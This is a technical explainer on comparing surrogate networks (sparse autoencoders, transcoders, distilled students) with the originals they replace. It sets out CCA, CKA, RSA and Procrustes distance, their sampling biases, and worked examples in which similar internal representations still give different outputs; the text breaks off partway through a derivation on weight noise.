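# Representational Similarity and Functional Agreement Between a Surrogate Network and the Original

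## Surrogate networks and two ways to compare them with the original

A surrogate network is a simplified or more interpretable model that replaces all or part of an original trained neural network. Researchers build surrogates because the originals are hard to interpret. A large language model does billions of multiplications to pick one next word, and few of the intermediate values correspond to anything a person could name. If a surrogate did the same job, people could study it instead.

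To check whether a surrogate network does the same job as the original, one can compare the two networks' outputs or their internal representations. People often compare the representations and treat a good score as evidence that the outputs agree.

### Layers, activations and the representation matrix

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes it to the next layer. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score per class. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron.

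To study a layer, researchers fix a set of inputs, run them all through the network and record the activations at that layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write the result as a matrix:

$$R = \left(f^{(l)} \circ f^{(l-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D}$$

Here $X$ holds the $N$ inputs, $f^{(1)}$ to $f^{(l)}$ are the first $l$ layers, and $D$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. The matrix $R$ is layer $l$'s representation of those inputs. For 1,000 photographs and a layer of 512 neurons, $R$ has 1,000 rows and 512 columns. Each row encodes one photograph, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all of them. The later layers, which turn the representation into an output, form the readout.

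Two networks that process the same photographs produce matrices whose rows correspond, one per photograph, but whose columns may not. Neuron 7 in one network has no special relation to neuron 7 in another, and the two layers may have different widths. Anyone defining a score of representational similarity must therefore choose which differences it ignores, such as a reordering of the neurons or a rotation of the whole space. The best-known scores (CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance) differ in what they ignore.

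Outputs are easier to compare than internal representations because each output column stands for the same class, such as "cat", in both networks. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a score that ignores column order would be useless for outputs, because two networks could count as equivalent even if they gave 100% probability to different classes.

### What a surrogate can replace

Some surrogates replace only a part of the original. The sparse autoencoder is the most familiar of these. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's release of such models for every layer of its Gemma 3 language models, define it by two steps:

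$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary, and $f(x)$ lists how much of each direction to use. In this release the dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and a million directions. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero, and the training target is between 10 and 150 active directions at a time. The training loss is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the number of active directions. To use the autoencoder as a surrogate, one replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the original network and runs the remaining layers unchanged, which is called splicing.

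A transcoder replaces a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rewrites a state. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process each position separately. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and learns to produce its output, again through a few active directions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features at once and left the attention layers in place. The largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by keeping only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

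Other surrogates keep the original's weights but simplify the vectors computed with them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets and then simplified the keys and queries, the vectors that determine where an attention layer attends. One version projected these vectors onto a few main directions of variation, and another grouped them into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of its cluster. They then compared the simplified networks with the originals on both attention patterns and final predictions. With the projection method, four dimensions were enough for nearly 100% agreement in predictions on test sentences whose bracket structures had appeared in training.

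A surrogate can also be a separate network with its own weights. Knowledge distillation, the standard way to make one, trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The imitation is rarely perfect. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often students and teachers agreed on the top prediction and found that agreement was always below 100%.

A student network may be no easier to interpret than its teacher, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. In preliminary experiments, they connected a sparse network to an existing dense one with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two networks before every attention layer and every MLP. One part of the training loss penalizes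 inaccurate translation. Another part penalizes differences between the dense network's output and the output of hybrid runs, which switch from one network to the other partway through.

A spliced autoencoder feeds into the original network's frozen readout, whereas a distilled student has its own readout. So even a perfect copy of the teacher's activations at a middle layer would not determine the student's output.

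### Measuring agreement of outputs

Functional agreement is how often or how closely two networks' outputs match on the same inputs. Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which their top predictions differ; *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to compare students with teachers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions. If the original gives each output $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and the surrogate gives it $q(y)$, the divergence is $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, averaged over inputs. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. The rise in loss is the increase in prediction error, measured against the correct answers, when the surrogate replaces the original.

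### Why look inside at all

Comparing outputs is enough when the surrogate only needs to make predictions with less compute. A surrogate used to explain the original should produce the same outputs through the same computation, so researchers also need to compare the two networks' internal representations.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrated this with models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because these features correlate with race in the data, a surrogate built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A reader who took the surrogate for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear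 model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race.

Ameisen and colleagues share this concern about their transcoders. For any single prompt, they can add correction terms that make the surrogate's outputs match the original's exactly, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms. Similar activations are partial evidence that the mechanisms match. Activations are the intermediate results of a computation, not the steps between them, but they constrain those steps in a way that outputs alone do not.

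The other reason is practical. A ten-class classifier produces ten numbers per input at its output and perhaps thousands at each earlier layer, and all of them can serve as training targets. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes classical distillation as ignoring much of the information in the teacher's internal computations, and surveys methods that also match chosen intermediate layers. Matching activations is even more convenient for a sparse autoencoder, which can be trained on stored activations from one layer without running the rest of the network. McDougall and colleagues trained their whole suite on reconstruction error, then fine-tuned a few models on a mixture of reconstruction error and the KL divergence caused by splicing, to find directions that matter for the original network's predictions. This extra stage would have little point if good reconstruction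 guaranteed good predictions.

### Four cases and two questions

Activations can be alike or not, and so can outputs.

| | Outputs agree | Outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations alike** | The surrogate passes both tests | A small internal difference has a large effect, or the readouts differ |
| **Activations not alike** | The surrogate reaches the same answers from different internal states | The surrogate fails both tests |

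The two comparisons disagree in the top-right and bottom-left cells, and both cases are easy to construct. Suppose the original network has a layer with two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a readout that adds them. A second network could store $10h_1$ and $h_2/10$ instead, with a readout that divides the first number by 10 and multiplies the second by 10 before adding. Its outputs are identical to the original's for every input, but two inputs that differ mainly in $h_2$ are far apart in the original representation and close together in the new one. For the opposite case, a network could keep $h_1$ and $h_2$ unchanged but subtract them in the readout, which changes the outputs without changing the representations.

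*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the extent of this freedom in networks with two linear layers. Unless something besides the task constrains the weights, the hidden representation can take almost any form while the network still solves the task perfectly. As an illustration, the paper includes a solution whose hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant when plotted.

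Mismatches also occur in surrogates used in practice. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used no learned dictionary and kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B. This worked badly until they trained one linear map to correct each layer's output. The surrogate's outputs then had a lower KL divergence from the original's than those of transcoders, but its error in reconstructing activations was still substantially higher. Some of that advantage may come from the training, because the correction was fitted partly to KL divergence and transcoders usually learn from reconstruction error alone, but this also shows that the two targets are different.

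Two questions follow from the table, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether internal similarity predicts output agreement, which matters to someone who has a high similarity score and wants to trust the surrogate's answers. The second is whether output agreement implies similar internals, which matters to someone whose surrogate already gives the right answers and who wants to use it to explain the original.

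*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question for a class of models that includes standard classifiers and language models like GPT-2. It starts from a known theorem that if two such models give exactly equal output probabilities on all inputs, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, as long as the representations span the whole space available to them. The paper proves that this does not extend to nearly equal probabilities, since two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no linear map can turn into one another.

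### Why the two measurements need not correlate

Klabunde and colleagues describe more than 50 measures of representational and functional similarity and conclude that one cannot, in general, expect the two kinds to correlate.

If the outputs of two networks differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole gap. But networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations. A high representational similarity score also does not guarantee similar outputs, because the score may not capture a kind of difference that matters for those networks.

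The proviso about the final layer does not apply to a spliced surrogate, because it uses the original's own readout. Any change in the output must therefore come from a change in the activations at the splice. But that change may be tiny, since moving a probability from 50.1% to 49.9% flips the prediction in a two-class problem. It may also leave the similarity score unchanged. CKA stays at its maximum when all of a layer's activations are rotated together, even though the frozen readout then receives vectors quite unlike those it was trained on.

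In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues advise using disagreement between outputs to test internal measures, because output disagreement is easy to interpret. If two networks behave very differently, at least one good internal measure should detect a difference somewhere. They also find internal measures much harder to choose between. It is often unclear which representations should count as equivalent, and different measures can give materially different results for the same pair of networks.

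Its conclusion, however, covers networks in general, including pairs that different people trained separately. A surrogate is usually trained to resemble its original, so the correlation could well be stronger for surrogates. Experiments are needed to measure how much stronger.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. The apparent conflict with the survey is mostly a difference in vocabulary. In the paper's basic definitions, two representations are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar if they contain the same information about the task. The outputs would coincide if each network had a perfect readout, one able to extract all the available information, but Almudévar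 and Ortega state explicitly that the predictions of arbitrary readouts need not be identical. The network that adds $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the one that subtracts them are therefore functionally similar, since their representations are the same, even though their answers differ. Functional agreement is stricter because it compares the answers the networks give using their actual readouts.

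## How CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance are computed

All the scores below compare two matrices, $A$ and $B$, which hold the original's and the surrogate's representations of the same $N$ inputs in the same order. $A$ has $D_A$ columns and $B$ has $D_B$, with $D_A \le D_B$. The first step is to center both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) also divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which removes differences in overall size.

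Centering removes the mean activation, so adding the same constant vector to every surrogate activation changes none of the centered scores. However, a frozen readout then receives shifted inputs and may produce different outputs.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how well weighted sums of one network's neurons can match weighted sums of the other's. It first finds the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ that maximize the correlation between $Aw_A$ and $Bw_B$, which is $\rho_1$. It then finds the pair of weighted sums with the highest correlation, $\rho_2$, among those uncorrelated with the first pair. This repeats, with each new pair uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no such sums left.

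In practice no search is necessary. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are orthonormal bases for the columns of $A$ and $B$, the correlations are the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$. Two averages are in common use:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{D_A}\sum_i \rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{D_A}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{\|Q_B^\top Q_A\|_F^2}{D_A}$$

Both run from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means every neuron in the narrower layer is an exact linear combination of neurons in the wider one.

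Plain CCA is invariant to any invertible linear map of the activations. Multiplying $A$ by an invertible matrix $M$ can rotate, stretch and shear the activations, but the set of available linear combinations stays the same, and so do the correlations. The usual justification for this invariance is that the next layer can undo the map. If that layer multiplies its input by weights $W$, then replacing $A$ with $AM$ and $W$ with $M^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged. The network that stored $10h_1$ and $h_2/10$ and compensated in its readout therefore gets a perfect CCA score, which is appropriate because its outputs match the original's. If the same activations were passed to the original's frozen readout, the score would still be perfect, but the outputs would differ.

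Two variants give less weight to minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each representation to the principal components that explain a fixed share of its variance, often 99%, and then runs CCA on what remains. It ignores an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

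$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i = Aw_A^i$ is the $i$-th matched combination and $a_j$ is the $j$-th column of $A$, so a combination gets more weight if it accounts for more of $A$'s activity. The weights come from only one network, which makes the score asymmetric. Implementations also differ. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) follows the reference code, which sums the absolute entries of $h_i$ instead.

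### When a layer has more units than there are inputs

Kornblith et al. (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity score that stays the same under every invertible linear map becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

The proof is short. Suppose $A$ and $A'$ are two representations of $N$ inputs, both with $D \ge N$ columns and both of rank $N$, meaning that no input's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Add $D - N$ rows to each matrix to make it square and invertible, and call the results $\tilde A$ and $\tilde A'$. The matrix $M = \tilde A^{-1}\tilde A'$ is then invertible, and $AM = A'$. Since the score ignores $M$, it must give $A$ and $A'$ the same value against any third representation $Z$. But $A$ and $A'$ were arbitrary. One could come from a trained network and the other from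 a random number generator. (Centering removes one dimension, which shifts the threshold by one and leaves the argument intact.)

This matters for sparse autoencoders because their dictionaries are wide. If CCA is run on the activations $f(x)$ of a million-direction Gemma Scope 2 dictionary over 10,000 tokens, there are far fewer tokens than directions, so the theorem applies provided the 10,000 sparse codes are linearly independent. Collecting more than a million tokens would avoid this, but the decomposition that CCA needs would then take a great deal of compute, which can grow with the cube of the number of units. It is easier to compare the original activations with the reconstruction $\hat x$, which has the same width and is also what the frozen readout receives after splicing.

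### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of inputs. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in $A$ and arrange the results in an $N \times N$ table, the Gram matrix $AA^\top$. Do the same for $B$. An entry is large and positive if the network's activations for those two inputs point in a similar direction. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

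$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle AA^\top, BB^\top\rangle}{\|AA^\top\|_F\,\|BB^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|B^\top A\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". The numerator is, up to a constant factor, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a classical measure of dependence. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the two Gram matrices are proportional, meaning one representation is a rotated, reflected and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. CKA is unaffected by those transformations but not by uneven stretching. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a network that stores $10h_1$ and $h_2/10$ gets a CKA of about 0.71 against the original, whereas CCA gives 1.

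Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|a_i - a_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are now rows of $A$. A small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mainly on which inputs lie very close together. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which keeps the score invariant to uniform scaling. They got similar results with the RBF and linear kernels in most experiments.

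The argument for ignoring rotations but not stretches is based on how networks learn. Gradient descent fits high-variance directions first, so stretching a representation changes what later layers learn from it. Rotating it makes no difference on average if the later layers start from random weights with no preferred direction. The argument therefore applies to a readout trained from scratch on the representation, but not to a frozen readout, whose preferred directions are already fixed.

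As a sanity check, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for PWCCA, and 1.4% and 10.6% for the two CCA averages. This result did much to make CKA popular, but CKA's advantage was less consistent in transformers trained to translate English into German. There, every score did reasonably well at most of the points tested, and mean squared CCA reached 95.2% against 73.6% for linear CKA on activations taken after the residual connection (where a sublayer's output is added to the running total). The test also measures how well a score recognizes corresponding layers, which is different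 from how well it predicts outputs.

### Representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and resembles CKA. For each network, it computes a dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, such as the Euclidean distance between their activations. With $N$ inputs, this gives a list of $N(N-1)/2$ numbers per network. The RSA score is the correlation between the two networks' lists, often Spearman's, which uses only the ranks. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that pairs of inputs far apart in one network also tend to be far apart in the other.

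Like CKA, RSA with Euclidean distances is unaffected by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. The rank version is also unaffected by any distortion that keeps all the distances in the same order, but CKA is not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, construct such a distortion that brings CKA close to zero when the inputs vary along few directions relative to their number. The difference between RSA and CKA disappears if one uses squared Euclidean distances, centers the two distance tables and skips the ranking. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, treat this centered form of RSA as equivalent to CKA. None of these versions corresponds to a frozen readout, which uses the activations themselves rather than the distances between them.

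Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the most literal of the scores. Rotate or reflect one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measure the gap that is left:

$$d^2(A,B) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|B - AQ\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\|A^\top B\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $A^\top B$. When the square is expanded, only the term $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(B^\top A Q)$ depends on $Q$. If $A^\top B$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the minimum is at $Q = UV^\top$, where the trace equals the sum of the singular values. (The minimization assumes equal widths, though one can pad the narrower matrix with zero columns.) After each matrix has been divided by its Frobenius norm, the squared distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no relation. Procrustes distance ignores rotation and reflection, and with normalization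 it also ignores uniform scaling. It therefore makes the same assumption about the readout as CKA. Without centering and normalization it is better suited to a frozen readout, because shifts and changes of scale then count as differences, but it still ignores rotations.

### Which directions count

CKA and Procrustes distance ignore the same transformations once the data are normalized, yet they can disagree badly about how similar two representations are. The singular value decomposition shows why. It splits $A$ into directions, each with a unit-length pattern $u_i^A$ over the inputs and a squared singular value $\lambda_i^A$ proportional to the variance along that direction. In these terms Kornblith and colleagues write the two scores as

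$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{D_A}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i^A, u_j^B\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^A\lambda_j^B\langle u_i^A, u_j^B\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^A)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^B)^2}}$$

CCA and CKA both add up the same squared overlaps between directions in the two networks' representations. CCA weights every overlap equally, regardless of variance. CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two directions, so a shared direction with 100 times the variance of another in both networks counts 10,000 times as much.

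For example, suppose the original layer has ten uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and nine with variance 1. One surrogate copies the large direction and fills the other nine with unrelated noise of the same variance. A second surrogate does the reverse. With plenty of inputs, the scores are:

| Score | Copies only the large direction | Copies only the nine small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA (1 = perfect match) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
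| Linear CKA (1 = perfect match) | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = perfect match, 2 = unrelated) | 0.17 | 1.83 |

The first surrogate's CKA score is almost perfect, although the surrogate has lost nine of the ten directions. Procrustes distance falls between the extremes because it uses a sum of singular values where CKA uses a sum of squares. Here its penalty is proportional to the share of variance lost, which is about 8% in the first case. CKA can also be insensitive to lost directions in real networks. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, smallest first, and had to remove 97% of them before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

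The same weighting can also make CKA too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations reduces CKA to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the shared signal occupies. A readout with zero weights on the noise would still give the same outputs. Copying neurons has a similar effect, since $c$ copies of a neuron contribute as much to every dot product as one neuron scaled by $\sqrt{c}$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push linear CKA to zero. A wide dictionary that spreads one concept over many near-identical directions could therefore lower CKA without losing any information.

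### Bias from few inputs, few units and network size

The formulas so far describe what each score would be with unlimited data. On a finite sample, two unrelated representations can look alike.

Suppose someone shuffles the rows of $B$, so that the surrogate's activations for one photograph sit opposite the original's activations for another. Any real correspondence is gone, but CKA does not drop to zero. Shi and colleagues give its exact average over all shuffles:

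$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{N-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It equals the number of directions if they share the variance equally and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Two representations with a participation ratio of 100 would get a CKA of 0.1 by chance on 1,001 inputs, and 0.5 on 201. This happens because the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, which compare each input with itself, are large in both networks whether or not the networks have anything in common.

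A wide sparse code is especially prone to this. If most pairs of inputs share few active directions, the code's Gram matrix is nearly diagonal and its participation ratio can approach the number of inputs.

Wider layers tend to have higher effective dimension, so their similarity scores tend to be higher. Gröger and colleagues prove that this happens even when there is a real signal, with measured CKA climbing toward 1 as width grows if the number of inputs and the true similarity are fixed. In their simulations with unrelated random data, PWCCA rose toward its ceiling once the width reached the number of inputs, mean CCA peaked near that width, and SVCCA and RSA barely changed with width. Depth adds another bias when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

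One remedy is "debiased" CKA, which replaces each HSIC term with an estimator that sets the diagonal entries to zero and corrects for the centering. Shi and colleagues show that its average over shuffles is exactly zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports shuffled scores of at most 0.00054 for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units on 25,000 inputs. However, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. The correction is exact for unrelated representations but only approximate for related ones, which are the usual case with surrogates.

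The other remedy works for any score. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one representation at least 200 times and recompute the score each time. They pool the shuffled scores with the real one, take the value $\tau$ at the 95th percentile, and rescale:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A perfect score is unchanged, and any score at or below $\tau$ becomes zero. If the reported number is a maximum over layers, each shuffle is applied to all layers at once and the maximum is recomputed, so that the baseline includes the effect of searching over layers.

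They used this to test the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions, the correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. When similarity was measured instead by the overlap between nearest neighbors, which depends only on which inputs are closest to each other, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

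Shi and colleagues object that calibration can create such a drop. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the layer with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the layer that produced the best match. In the LLaMA-1 model family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend with language-model size kept its sign. This problem mostly doesn't arise for surrogates, since it is usually clear from the start which layer a surrogate replaces, but they still need the correction for width.

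Kang and colleagues show that sampling too few neurons, by contrast, makes CCA and CKA underestimate similarity, because the main directions of a small sample drift away from those of the full layer. The analysis by Xiong and colleagues also suggests that CKA is too low because the terms in its denominator compare each representation with itself, and pairing each neuron with itself inflates them. Neuroscientists can rarely avoid the problem, because they record only a small fraction of the cells in a brain region, but with an artificial network one can use every unit.

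Xiong and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the two centered Gram matrices (each divided by its number of neurons) instead of the angle between them. The square of this distance does have an unbiased estimator. They concede that the distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, which may be undesirable. This could be an advantage for a spliced surrogate, since the frozen readout is usually sensitive to scale too.

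Calibration against shuffled inputs is a weak test of a surrogate. A score above $\tau$ is evidence of some relation between the two representations, and there will almost always be some relation if the surrogate was trained to reproduce the original's activations. Ding and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, the distance between two networks that differ only in their random seed.

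## When similar activations imply the same outputs, and when they do not

Suppose the last hidden layer of an original network has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both average zero over the inputs, they are independent of each other, and their variances are 100 and 1. The readout ignores $h_1$ and outputs the sign of $h_2$, which is positive for half the inputs. Now consider three surrogates for this layer:

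- Surrogate A keeps $h_1$ and sets $h_2$ to zero.
- Surrogate B keeps both neurons and adds a third, independent of them, with variance 10,000. The readout gives the new neuron zero weight.
- Surrogate C keeps $h_1$ and replaces $h_2$ with $-h_2$.

Because the neurons are uncorrelated, the matrices in the CKA formula are diagonal, and each score takes one line:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_A = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\cdot 100} \approx 0.99995$$

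$$\mathrm{CKA}_B = \frac{100^2+1^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2+10{,}000^2}} \approx 0.01$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}_C = \frac{100^2+(-1)^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}} = 1$$

With surrogate A, the frozen readout receives zero for every input, so it always gives the same answer and matches the original half the time. With B, it receives the correct $h_2$ and always matches. With C, it receives $h_2$ with the wrong sign and never matches.

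| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = perfect match) | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Variance explained, neuron by neuron | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Agreement with the frozen readout | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement with a refitted readout | 50% | 100% | 100% |

CKA and Procrustes distance rank the three surrogates in exactly the wrong order. CCA detects that A has lost something, but only because A still has a dead second neuron. Without that neuron, the average covers only $h_1$ and rises to 1. Variance explained ranks the surrogates correctly, but it is 99% for surrogate A, whose answers are no better than chance.

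Although the variances are extreme, it is not unusual for a readout to multiply a small feature by a large weight, so a feature's variance does not determine how much the output depends on it.

A CKA close to 1 does guarantee something about the activations. *Contravariance Theory* proves that after the best rotation and rescaling, the mean squared error between two representations is at most

$$\|K\|_F\sqrt{2r(1-\mathrm{CKA})}$$

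where $K$ is the original's centered Gram matrix divided by the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices, once rescaled to the same size. For surrogate A, $\|K\|_F$ is about 100 and $r$ is 2, so the bound is 1.41 out of a total variance of 101. The actual error is 1. That is a tight guarantee about the activations and a useless one about the outputs, because losing $h_2$ altogether costs only 1.

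### One function, almost any hidden geometry

Surrogate C would have matched the original's outputs if its readout had compensated for the change in its activations. Braun and colleagues study this kind of compensation in a network with two linear layers, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, where the hidden activations are $W_1x$. As in the argument for CCA's invariance, multiplying $W_1$ on the left by any invertible matrix $Q$ leaves the outputs unchanged if the readout becomes $W_2Q^{-1}$. The hidden activations $H$ (here with one column per input) then become $QH$, and their Gram matrix, called the similarity matrix below, changes from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top Q^\top QH$. It stays the same for every $H$ only if $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, which means that $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Surrogate C applies such a reflection to the activations but does not apply $Q^{-1}$ in the readout.

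The hidden layer can also carry input directions unrelated to the task, provided the readout can cancel any interference they cause. Surrogate B is the simplest case because these directions cause no interference.

Braun and colleagues then ask which extra conditions would remove the freedom. They describe four nested or overlapping sets of weights, all of which reach the lowest possible training error:

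| Type of solution | What it minimizes besides the training error | Hidden similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, the size of the whole input-output map | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, the size of the hidden activations and the readout | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, the size of both weight matrices | Unique |

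The least-squares condition restricts only the product $W_2W_1$, in which $Q$ cancels, so it does not determine the similarity matrix. The two minimum-norm conditions restrict the factors separately. In the scalar case, if $w_2w_1$ must equal 4, then $w_1=4, w_2=1$ and $w_1=2, w_2=2$ both work, but only the balanced pair $w_1=w_2=2$ (or its negative) minimizes $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Similarly, once the matrix factors are balanced, the only remaining choice is a rotation or reflection, which does not affect the similarity matrix.

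As an example, the paper uses a task in which a network learns where each of several items belongs in a hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy have similar hidden activations. The minimum-weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. Both similarity matrices are unique but they are not the same, so RSA between one network of each type gives an imperfect score even when the two compute the same function. (They coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.)

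Why would a network end up with a constrained solution? One candidate is noise, and here the kind of noise matters. If random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ hits the inputs, it passes through the whole network and adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$$

to the expected loss. Once again only the product appears. A network can be as robust to input noise as possible and still have a nearly arbitrary hidden geometry.

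Noise in the weights is different. With random errors $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$ in the two weight matrices, the output becomes

$$(W_2+\Xi_2)(W_1+\Xi_1)x = W_2W_1x + W_2\Xi_1x + \Xi_2W_1x + \Xi_2\Xi_1x$$

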